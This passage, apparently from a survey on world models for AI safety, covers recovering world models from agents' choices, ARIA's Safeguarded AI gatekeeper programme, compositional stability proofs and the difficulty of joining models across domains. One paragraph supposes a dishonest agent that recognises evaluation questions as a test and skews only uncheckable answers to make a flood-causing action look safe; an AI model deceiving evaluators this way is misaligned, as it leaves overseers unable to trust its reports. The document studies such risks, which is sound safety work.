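$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Holding at level 8 causes a flood with probability 0.1. For that transition, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
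|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.042 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must still have an accurate world model if it does so on deep enough goals. The goals must be much deeper to guarantee that the model is accurate about rare events. For a flood probability of 0.001 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error is larger than the probability until the depth passes about 2,200.

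### Asking the agent to choose

To estimate the flood probability, evaluators give the agent a compound goal. It must either open the drain in the first hour and then have at most $k$ floods in 20 trials, or hold in the first hour and then have more than $k$. In each trial, the agent gets the water to level 8, holds, and sees whether a flood follows. The goal has a depth of 41, with two steps for each trial and one for the first action, which only shows which branch the agent has chosen.

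The chances of success with the best policy are:

| $k$ | At most $k$ floods | More than $k$ floods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The algorithm raises $k$ until the agent switches to "at most $k$". A perfect agent switches at $k = 2$, and the estimate is $(k - 0.5)/20 = 0.075$. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 may choose any branch that is at least 60 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. At $k = 1$, "at most $k$" has a 0.39 chance of success and the other branch has 0.61. The ratio is 64 per cent, so this agent may switch early, giving an estimate of 0.025. With more trials, it can choose the wrong branch over a smaller share of the values of $k$. Evaluators then repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. They need only the agent's first action each time, so they can do this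 without flooding a cellar.

The theorem is less surprising given the goals its proof uses. An agent can hardly choose well between the goals "at most two floods" and "more than two" without information about how often floods happen. A real agent might be very capable at ordinary tasks but bad at these odd ones, and then the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can underestimate what an agent knows, for instance if the agent has a good model but plans badly.

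### Errors at different goal depths

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible results. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of trials in which the outcome always occurs and a run in which it never does. If the chance of a flood is 10%, one flood in one trial is about as likely as 22 trials in a row without a flood ($0.9^{22}$ is 0.098), so the probability can be calculated from the length at which the agent switches. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

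| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than about 50 hardly reduce the error further, probably because most of what remains comes from the agent itself. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the depth they could manage with an average failure rate of 0.04.

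Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The algorithm still worked because their average failure rate was low. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there. It does not show how well the algorithm would work on a large model-free agent.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

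At level 8, an agent that cares only about keeping the cellar dry for the next hour opens the drain whether the probability that holding would cause a flood is 0.1 or 0.9. It needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all next-step goals gives no general bound on the transition probabilities. They consider an environment where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probabilities.

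The compound goals would work even in that environment, because they require the agent to compare the number of floods with $k$, and changing $k$ provides a scale. A developer who makes an agent safer by restricting it to immediate goals would therefore lose the guarantee that it contains a recoverable model.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a related theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. It covers a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as whether to recommend an umbrella. The theorem assumes that the agent's expected utility is within $\delta$ of the best possible after each of a large set of changes. These include forcing a variable to take some value, hiding one of the agent's inputs, and choosing at random between such interventions. Except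 in finely tuned cases, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. When $\delta$ is small, the model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$.

Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, usually after a low barometer reading, and an umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. Someone pushes the needle to "low" and tells the agent they have done so. If the agent has learned that the weather moves the barometer, it ignores the reading and recommends no umbrella. If it has learned that the barometer causes rain, it recommends one. A second test recovers the normal chance of rain, $p$. Rain is forced with probability $q$, the weather is otherwise normal, and the agent must decide without seeing the barometer. If it starts recommending an umbrella when $q$ reaches 0.286, then $0.286 + 0.714p = 0.5$, so $p$ is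 0.3.

The 2024 theorem concerns a fixed objective in changing environments, while the 2025 theorem concerns changing goals in a fixed environment that the agent's actions affect. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. For example, the probabilities of tomorrow's weather and barometer reading, given today's, don't generally show whether the weather moves the barometer or the barometer moves the weather within a day. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, as long as nobody tampers with the barometer. The stronger requirement is often the relevant one for safety work, since powerful AI systems change the conditions in which they operate. Bengio's Scientist AI would learn causal theories by design, whereas agents that adapt well to new environments would acquire them as a by-product.

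### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version of the result for agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two branches always gets at least half the best success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about the world. In the flood example, with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, allowing random choices raises the error bound from 0.045 to 0.085. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals with only two sequences are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

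His result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent that can't see the water level can open and close the drain at random until it happens to have held at level 8 twenty times. There is no time limit, so this is an optimal way to carry out the trials. The agent can achieve the goal without knowing that it has, and it needs to know the flood probability only for its first choice. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, recovery can fail. In an environment where every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know any of the transition probabilities.

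Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids hidden states by asking about future observations. An evaluator specifies some actions, and the agent bets on whether an event will follow. Simple bets reveal too little, because a perfect agent would bet against a flood whether the chance was 0.036, as in the earlier example with the unreliable gauge, or 0.4.

Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are 100 lotteries, with chances of 0.5 per cent, 1.5 per cent and so on. The agent prefers the flood bet to the first four, which gives an estimate of 4 per cent. With $K$ lotteries and an average failure rate of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most

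$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries, this limits the typical error to 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average failure rate of 1 per cent. An agent that does well on such bets must also remember what matters for them. If two histories end with the same gauge reading but call for opposite and confident bets, the agent's memory must differ between them.

For fully observed environments, Nayebi also proves a version of the 2025 theorem that assumes a limit only on the agent's average failure rate, which is closer to the experiment. But its bound on the average error exceeds that failure rate however deep the goals are. If an agent falls short by 2 per cent on average, the bound is above 0.02, which is too loose to be useful to a household that accepts a flood probability of only 0.001.

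### Using the recovered model as a safety check

Richens and colleagues hope that recovered models will supply the world models that safety proposals need. This is appealing because a recovered model's guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long-term goals, which is also when the agent becomes more dangerous. A verifier could use the recovered model to predict the results of the agent's plans and reject those that the agent has enough information to recognise as harmful. The verifier would miss harm that the agent fails to foresee, because it would share the agent's mistakes.

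The number of questions is a serious obstacle. The small test environment already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A state described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible values, which makes more than $10^{18}$ pairs of states for each action. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) offer a more manageable approach in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They argue that agents able to carry out a limited set of instructions must have partial world models, which cover only the relevant situations and actions. In their tests on tabletop robot tasks, planning was more efficient with partial models than with full ones. However, the parts left out may be the ones that matter for safety. For example, an agent that has only ever had to manage the water level might not know how often people go down to the cellar.

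Evaluators also can't easily check that the agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply. The failure rate is measured against the best possible policy, and calculating that policy's success rate requires the true transition probabilities. The agent's success rate alone is a poor substitute. At $k = 1$ in the flood example, even a perfect agent succeeds only 61 per cent of the time, and an evaluator who knew only this success rate could conclude no more than that the agent's failure rate was at most 39 per cent.

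A dishonest agent would make this worse. If it recognised the questions as a test, it could choose "at most $k$ floods" too early and make holding look safe. Evaluators could compare some of its answers with known probabilities, but it might answer those questions correctly and distort only the answers that people can't check.

The assumption that the agent can return to every state excludes permanent harm. It means that no option is ever lost for good, so the simplest version of the relative reachability penalty would always be zero. The trials also depend on this assumption because the agent has to repeat the same action from the same state many times, which is possible if the action floods a cellar but not if it kills someone.

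Transition probabilities are also not enough to determine whether an action harmed a particular person. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.5 whether or not an AI system gives her a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of all patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities give the same transition probabilities. Nayebi proves that even a perfectly recovered model can't generally distinguish such cases.

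### From the agent's terms to human ones

The 2025 algorithm needs a list of states before it can query the agent. If evaluators write the list, the recovered model is in terms they understand. But a human description of a household or a hospital leaves out many details that affect what happens next, so the transition probabilities between the listed states depend on those missing details and the theorem's assumptions fail. The agent's own representation may include the details, but as thousands of unlabelled numbers. Someone would have to work out which of those numbers represent, for example, a person being in the cellar.

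Researchers could train a translator on cases in which people know the answer. Suppose a camera films the cellar. One translator might report whether someone is there, and another whether a person watching the camera footage would think so. Both are right whenever the footage is accurate, so no number of such cases would distinguish them. They disagree when someone is out of view, which is when the household most needs the agent's knowledge. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Richens and colleagues mention the difficulty of overseeing an agent that knows more than its supervisor, but their algorithm doesn't provide a translation.

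Nayebi's bets avoid part of the problem, because people can state them in ordinary words without a list of states. An evaluator could ask the agent to choose between a lottery and a bet that the cellar alarm will sound if the drain stays closed. This works for events that people can observe afterwards. But a bet on whether the household will be worse off requires someone to decide what counts as worse and to notice if it happens.

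## The Safeguarded AI programme's search for one modelling language

Epidemic models usually consist of differential equations, the ACAS X model is a Markov decision process, and WorldCoder writes its models in Python. If a safety question involves several such models, a verifier needs a common language to combine them in. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build one through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme.

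The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, hoped to put the ideas of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper into practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a proof of safety relative to a world model. Experts with no training in mathematics would write the world models with help from AI, and models of different domains would connect to each other. In his examples, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic.

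### From one huge model to a language for many

Dalrymple's earlier plan was more ambitious. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* describes using language models close to human level to turn scientific knowledge into one enormous formal model, which people would check line by line. The model would work at several scales. It could ignore molecules while a robot crossed a room, but if the robot mixed chemicals, the model would need enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Where scientists disagree, it would contain several theories. It was unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

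By 2024 Dalrymple wanted separate models of whatever mattered for a given task, and only the language for writing them had to be general. People would still audit every model, because each proof depends on one. He called the language a meta-ontology, meaning a framework for writing ontologies, which list the kinds of things in the world and their possible relationships. Differential equations are one example of a meta-ontology, since they can describe a water tank or a power grid. Dalrymple based this approach on an argument by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that the world is too complex for people to build its contents into an AI system by hand.

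The language would have to cover differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid systems, probabilistic programs and Petri nets. A Petri net describes a process by moving tokens between places. A token might stand for a repair crew that goes from "free" to "at work". To predict blackouts, an engineer might describe a grid's frequency with a differential equation, the failure of its cables with a Markov process and the repair crews with a Petri net. In a common language, the three models could share variables and a clock. Neural networks would fit too, because mathematically they are continuous functions. They are so large, however, that they need special ways of being stored.

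The same language would express specifications. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Transition probabilities alone can't determine what would have happened to that person, as the earlier drug example showed, so his list of models to unify also includes causal models.

### Reasoning with sets of probabilities

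Dalrymple wanted to combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one framework. His earlier plan relied for this on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. It replaces a single probability distribution with a set $K$ of distributions and judges a plan by its expected value under the worst of them:

$$\min_{p \in K}\ \mathbb{E}_p[U]$$

Here $U$ measures how good the outcome is. Suppose two cables supply a town, and $U$ is 1 if the town keeps its power and 0 if both cables fail. A storm will bring down one cable, equally likely to be either one. A saboteur will also cut one, and nobody can justify any probabilities for his choice. If he chooses before the storm, the storm has a 0.5 chance of bringing down the other cable, whichever he picks, so the worst-case value is 0.5. If he can wait until after the storm, $K$ also contains the case in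 which he always cuts the surviving cable, so the worst-case value is 0.

This complicates the design of a modelling language. In an ordinary probabilistic program, we can swap two instructions that don't use each other's results without changing the answer. Here, swapping the storm and the saboteur raises the worst-case risk of a blackout from 0.5 to 1. Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, noted that this was inconvenient and asked whether naming the variables could help. Any solution has to let modellers specify what each unpredictable party knows when it acts, which matters if that party is an attacker or an AI system.

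Infra-Bayesianism also faced practical obstacles. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, no infra-Bayesian simulation was known to have been run, and Kosoy claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the theory. The second obstacle is serious because domain experts are supposed to audit the models.

ARIA later funded Kosoy's research as one of 22 theory projects. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's overview of those projects, the teams are to jointly write a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs.

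### Joining a controller to a power grid

Much of this work uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the relations between them and how those relations combine. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026), both funded by ARIA, use it to join parts of a system that engineers have checked separately.

In the simplest case, each part is a machine with a state $s$ that receives an input $i$. A function $u$ gives its next state, and a function $v$ gives the output that other parts can see. The engineer supplies a set of safe states $\varphi$, an assumption $\alpha$ about the inputs and a guarantee $\gamma$ about the outputs, and then proves that

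$$\varphi(s) \land \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

A safe state stays safe as long as the inputs meet the assumption, and the output of a safe state always meets the guarantee.

Suppose a grid's frequency is $x$ hundredths of a hertz away from its target. Every second, a battery adds a correction $b$, and changes in demand add a disturbance $d$:

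$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + b_t + d_t \qquad b_{t+1} = -0.1\,x_t$$

| Part | Assumption about its inputs | Guarantee about its output |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $b$ and $d$ are each between −2 and 2 | $x$ is between −20 and 20 |
| Battery controller | $x$ is between −20 and 20 | $b$ is between −2 and 2 |

The grid's guarantee follows because 0.8 × 20 + 2 + 2 = 20, and the controller's because 0.1 × 20 = 2. Each part relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular because the outputs at one step are the inputs for the next. If both parts start within their limits, their current outputs meet the guarantees, so both are still within their limits a second later. The same reasoning applies to every second after that. The only assumption needed about the world outside the joined system is that $d$ stays between −2 and 2.

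Capucci and Myers treat the wiring between the parts as the same kind of mathematical object as the parts. Engineers can therefore use a certified combination as one part of a larger system. They can also replace a part without redoing the other proofs. If they replaced the battery's formula with a neural network, they would only have to prove that the network's output stays between −2 and 2 for every reading between −20 and 20. Another rule in the paper transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one that it simulates, much as a sound abstraction does.

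The joint proof gives a loose bound. It allows a deviation of up to 20, but if $x$ and $b$ both start at zero, the deviation can never exceed 6.7. Without the battery it could approach 10. The bound is loose because the interface records only the size of the correction, not that it tends to oppose the deviation. From these proofs alone, the battery would seem to make the grid less stable. A more detailed interface could fix this, but each part's proof would then depend on more facts about the other. Someone also has to justify the limit on $d$. If a lockdown shifted demand by 3 in one second, the guarantee would no longer apply, so the engineers would need an epidemic model that could rule this out.

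### Combining certificates of stability

A system that stays within its limits may still swing back and forth forever. To show that it settles down, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a score, rather like energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the score always falls, the system returns to equilibrium, and nobody has to solve its equations to know this. For a system with an outside disturbance $a$, a simple version of the condition is

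$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} \le \alpha(a) - \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is now the score and $\alpha(a)$ measures the strength of the disturbance. When the disturbance stops, $\alpha(a)$ is zero and the score dies away. If the disturbance continues but $\alpha(a)$ never exceeds 5, the score eventually settles at 5 or below.

Capucci and Myers show how to combine such certificates when one part feeds another. Suppose a controller follows its own schedule and sends power to a grid. Their scores are $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and the controller's output can raise the grid's score at a rate of at most $0.4\varphi_1$. Adding the two conditions gives

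$$\frac{d}{dt}(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2) \le \alpha_1(a) + 0.4\,\varphi_1 - \varphi_1 - \varphi_2 \le \alpha_1(a) - 0.6\,(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$$

The sum of the scores is therefore a Lyapunov function for the pair. Capucci and Myers call the allowance for the controller's influence "slack". The slacks add up as engineers join more parts, and in this example their total must stay below 1 for the score to fall. The test compares what the controller guarantees with what the grid assumes, although the paper's example seems to swap the labels of the two parts.

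If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.4, the test would fail even though the pair is stable. Counting the controller's score three times reduces the factor to 0.4, and the test then passes. Rescaling doesn't help if the grid also influences the controller with a factor of 1.2, because reducing one factor increases the other. Real controllers usually respond to the grid, so engineers would need parts that influence each other less, or a more detailed analysis of the pair.

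The paper gives some support to the idea of a common language, because the same pattern of assumptions and guarantees works for machines that move in steps, partly observed random processes, and differential equations. But the paper's general method did not cover Lyapunov functions, so Capucci and Myers had to construct that case separately. They also leave the software, and much of the work on partly observed random processes, for later.

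### The programme changes course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning area. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would train AI systems to write world models, find proofs and control machines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

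Nora Ammann then took over as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the modelling and proof tools and gives a further reason for the change. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He estimated that they would have good reason to cooperate if this approach made AI safe within 15 years and meanwhile offered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Ammann considered a timely international consensus less likely than before, so she decided to focus on making society more resilient.

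ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page in November 2026, also says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This also weakens Dalrymple's case for keeping the public from direct contact with the most capable systems, because his case assumed that developers would be willing to hold those systems back.

| | Plan in 2024 | Position in November 2026 |
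|---|---|---|
| Modelling language | One framework for many kinds of model | Still an aim, with 22 theory projects |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | AI controllers for physical systems such as power grids | Eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |
| Wider goal | International agreement to use gatekeepers | Greater resilience to attacks and accidents |

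Cybersecurity came first because it is urgent and software projects produce results quickly. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. ARIA chose eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals, describes how such teams would work in eight-week cycles. They would spend six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent team would then attack it for a week, because a specification can leave out a real route of attack, and the last week would go to reviewing the results and choosing the next target. According to the call, ARIA wants AI to do the proving because people do it slowly. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system,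 took people about 27 years of combined work, or roughly one year per 340 lines. In a 2025 benchmark, AI systems wrote verified programs for between 27 and 82 per cent of the specifications they received, depending on the programming language.

### What remains of the general aim

ARIA said it narrowed its focus because of faster AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and weaker prospects for international agreement. It did not cite a failed attempt to join models of different domains, so the change is not evidence that general modelling failed. ARIA also put more money into the tools that such attempts would need.

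Ammann's plan keeps the common language and still requires it to handle continuous, random and Knightian behaviour. She compares the ambition to the 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most modern databases. The software would store world models, specifications and proofs together, and could reject changes without a valid proof. ARIA had offered £14.2 million for this software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in November 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the tools.

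However, the change removed the best opportunity to test the general idea. Nine teams started work on applications in safety-critical areas in 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA let them finish but cancelled the next round, which was meant to deploy AI solutions in physical systems. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. This is useful progress on modelling one industry, but a test of the common language would have to connect such a library to, for example, a model of an epidemic that changes the demand for medicines, and then compare the combined predictions with what happened.

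Success in cybersecurity would be weaker evidence for the general aim, because the world model there can be unusually small. ARIA restricts the problem to attacks made by sending data to a computer, and argues that engineers can in principle describe all of them. It leaves out deceived employees, compromised suppliers, physical leaks of information and misconfigured systems, such as the practice network in the earlier example. By the estimates ARIA cites, the attacks it includes account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

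Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and to scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. For the scientific models, she suggests the tools may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could show that two models give different figures for how many people are at work during a lockdown, but not whether people will really stay at home.

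## Why the modelling problem grows with the number of domains

The models that a common language would have to join differ in almost every respect, as one example of each kind shows.

| Case | State | Source of dynamics | Data on interventions | Human response | Measured accuracy | Domain of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X for airliners | 5 variables | Equations and probabilities chosen by engineers | Over 100,000 recorded encounters with TCAS alerts, and 279 test encounters | The pilot's delay, as a probability | Near collisions cut to 4.8% in simulation | Two aircraft and trained pilots |
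| Dreamer 4 | Latent, with no named variables | Learned from 2,541 hours of play | Recorded key presses and mouse movements | None | People completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it | Minecraft, with a memory of 9.6 seconds |
| PoE-World | Objects on a screen | Small programs written by a language model | Under 4,000 frames and steps of play | None | Whole next observation right in 31% of frames | One video game at a time |
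| Qwen-AgentWorld | Text of the session so far | Learned from over ten million interactions | Recorded commands and clicks | None | 58.7 out of 100 from a judge | Seven kinds of software, without hidden facts |
| GenCast | 84 variables at over a million points | Learned from 40 years of weather | None | None | Better than the physical ensemble on 97.4% of measures | 15 days ahead, but weak on cyclone winds |
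| Cell models | Nearly 20,000 genes | Learned from experiments | 100 single genes and 124 pairs | None | Larger errors than simple addition | A few types of cancer cell |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Weekly deaths by place | Mostly the median of many models | No controlled ones | Mostly assumed | Error 39% below a no-change forecast | Four weeks ahead, in steady trends |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable. Zidan and colleagues point out that researchers judge video generators by how their output looks, game-playing agents by reward and medical models by clinical results. The ACAS X figure measures how much the advisories helped, not how accurate the predictions were. Zidan and colleagues also consider it unresolved whether one general model can match specialised ones where safety is at stake.

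ACAS X is the only case with both data on interventions and an explicit model of how people respond.

Suppose an AI system orders medicines, plans shifts and schedules deliveries for a hospital. Predicting whether this will harm a patient could require ten component models: patients' bodies, the staff, medicine suppliers, road traffic, the power grid, the weather, a local epidemic, the hospital's computers, its finances and the public's reactions. Worden similarly thinks that any world model for safe AI must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one.

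### Interactions between components

Ten components form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Each pair is a possible link that someone has to model or rule out. In the hospital, a heatwave raises the demand for electricity, a power cut warms the vaccine fridges, and a shortage of vaccine prolongs the epidemic that keeps nurses at home. The combined prediction would be wrong if nobody had included the link from the grid to the fridges, even if every component model were accurate. Some effects depend on three components at once. For example, a backup generator is no help if the power fails while floods keep fuel lorries off the roads. Ten components form 120 groups of three, and fifty form 19,600.

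Errors in the components also add up. Let $F_i$ be the event that component $i$ turns out to be wrong in a way that matters, and suppose each has a probability of at most 0.01. The union bound then gives

$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_{10}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(F_i) \le 0.1$$

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure would be at most 0.096 if they were independent, and at most 0.01 if they always happened together. With fifty components the bound is 0.5, and with a hundred it is 1, which places no limit on a probability.

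The links can be wrong too. If each of the 45 links also fails with probability at most 0.01, the bound for ten components rises to 0.55. To bring the bound back to 0.1, each component and link would need a failure probability below about 0.0018. With fifty components, that probability would need to be below about 0.00008.

The union bound also requires each model's 0.01 failure probability to hold inside the combined system. A model of medicine suppliers might fail in one of every hundred ordinary months but much more often during an epidemic. If the engineers tested it only in ordinary months, they can't use 0.01 for it in a sum that covers epidemics.

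The assume-guarantee method that Capucci and Myers developed for the Safeguarded AI programme helps with this. Engineers would state the conditions that the supplier model assumes, such as a limit on how many drivers are ill, and the epidemic model would have to guarantee that limit. They can then check each component against its conditions instead of testing every combination. But they still have to know which conditions to state, and the method does not detect that the fridges share a circuit with the laundry.

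### How much detail to include

A model of the hospital's medicine stock might record only that it has 100 doses of a vaccine. That is enough to decide when to order more, but not to predict how many doses would be lost if the AI system switched off one of two fridges for maintenance. The loss would be 90 doses if that fridge held 90, and 10 if it held 10. A model that records only the total has no single right answer, however much data its builders collect.

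*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) makes the general point that the interventions people want to study constrain how detailed the model must be. Each domain brings new interventions and new harms, so adding one can require more detail in the others. For example, modellers may need to track which fridge holds which dose only once they add the power supply, because an outage could spoil the doses in some fridges and not others.

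The components may also use different units of time. Suppose the hospital's generator can supply 100 units of power, and demand averages 80 over a week but reaches 110 for an hour every evening. An epidemic model that works in weeks can pass on only the average, which suggests there is no shortage.

Training determines how much detail a learned model keeps, which makes omissions harder to find. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a family of models that predict only what helps with a task, such as MuZero, which plans moves in games without reconstructing what the board or screen will look like. Such a model can lose facts that matter only for safety, as the warehouse robot's latent state lost the worker behind the door.

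Engineers can start with a coarse but sound abstraction and add detail only where it could change the decision. The coarse stock model can soundly predict that switching off a fridge will destroy between 0 and 100 doses. If the hospital can spare all 100, nobody has to count the doses in each fridge. If it can't, the verifier's failure to approve the action shows where more detail is needed. This works only for harms listed in the specification, because an unlisted harm won't prompt anyone to refine the model.

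### The same data, different effects

Observational records can fit several causal models equally well even though the models disagree about what a new action would do. Weichwald and Peters give an example whose first two variables are enough to show this. Let $Z_1$ be the dose of a drug that a patient receives and $Z_2$ the severity of her illness, both measured from their averages. $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent random influences with mean 0 and variance 1. The two models are

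$$\text{A:}\quad Z_2 = N_2, \quad Z_1 = Z_2 + N_1 \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad Z_1 = \sqrt{2}\,N_1, \quad Z_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}N_2$$

In model A, doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and the drug has no effect on the illness. In model B, the drug makes patients ill. In both models, the dose has a variance of 2, the severity has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Since all the variables follow bell curves, these numbers determine the whole distribution, so no amount of data on dose and severity can distinguish the models. In both, patients who happen to receive a dose of 3 have an average severity of 1.5.

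Now an AI system proposes to set the dose to 3 for everyone. Under A the average severity stays at 0, and under B it rises to 1.5. A verifier using only the records could not tell whether the plan was harmless.

Knowing which variable came first would settle this case, but an unrecorded cause of both can create the same problem even when the data records exact times. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. According to a theorem about this hierarchy, observations alone leave some effects of actions undetermined for almost all causal models. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to the decision processes that world models describe.

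Experiments can distinguish between causal models that fit the same observations. The algorithm in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with all the models that fit the observations. It chooses an intervention for which two of them predict different results, performs it on the real system and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention below a cost limit would separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the results of all such interventions, even if several remain.

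The researchers tested this on image classifiers. In the training images, the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit, so a network could use either the shape or the colour. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when they edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those based on shape in 26 per cent of cases. The algorithm needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

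Some certificates were void because none of the candidate models described how the network worked. Twenty more random edits exposed 69 per cent of these void certificates.

The number of experiments needed grows with the number of domains. With yes-or-no results, $n$ experiments can distinguish at most $2^n$ models. If each of the 45 pairs among ten components may or may not be linked, and every combination predicts something different, finding the right model takes at least 45 experiments in the worst case. For fifty components, it takes at least 1,225. The hospital also can't perform some of the experiments it most needs, such as giving patients a dose that may be poisonous.

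### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A model can be right on average and still be wrong about the plan a planner chooses. Suppose the best plan for the hospital is worth 10 and the alternatives are each worth 7. The model's estimate for each plan is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. If the best plan's estimate is 8 and at least one alternative's is 9, the planner picks an alternative, expecting a value of 9 and getting 7. This happens 25 per cent of the time with one alternative and almost 50 per cent of the time with ten.

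A search through more plans finds more errors as well as more good plans. If the plans are about equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the overestimate of the chosen plan's value grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln L}$, where $L$ is the number of plans. Five possible actions in each of ten domains make 9.8 million combinations, and the formula then gives an overestimate of 5.7 standard deviations. The true figure would be lower if plans that share actions also share errors.

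In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors in simulated tasks, such as pushing a block, by carrying out every plan a planner was considering. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but led to significantly better choices in only seven. In one task, prediction error fell by 23 per cent and the chosen plan changed in 80 per cent of situations, but 13 per cent of the new choices were better and 16 per cent were worse. The researchers explain that an error shared by all the plans doesn't affect their ranking, so training can remove a large shared error without improving the choice.

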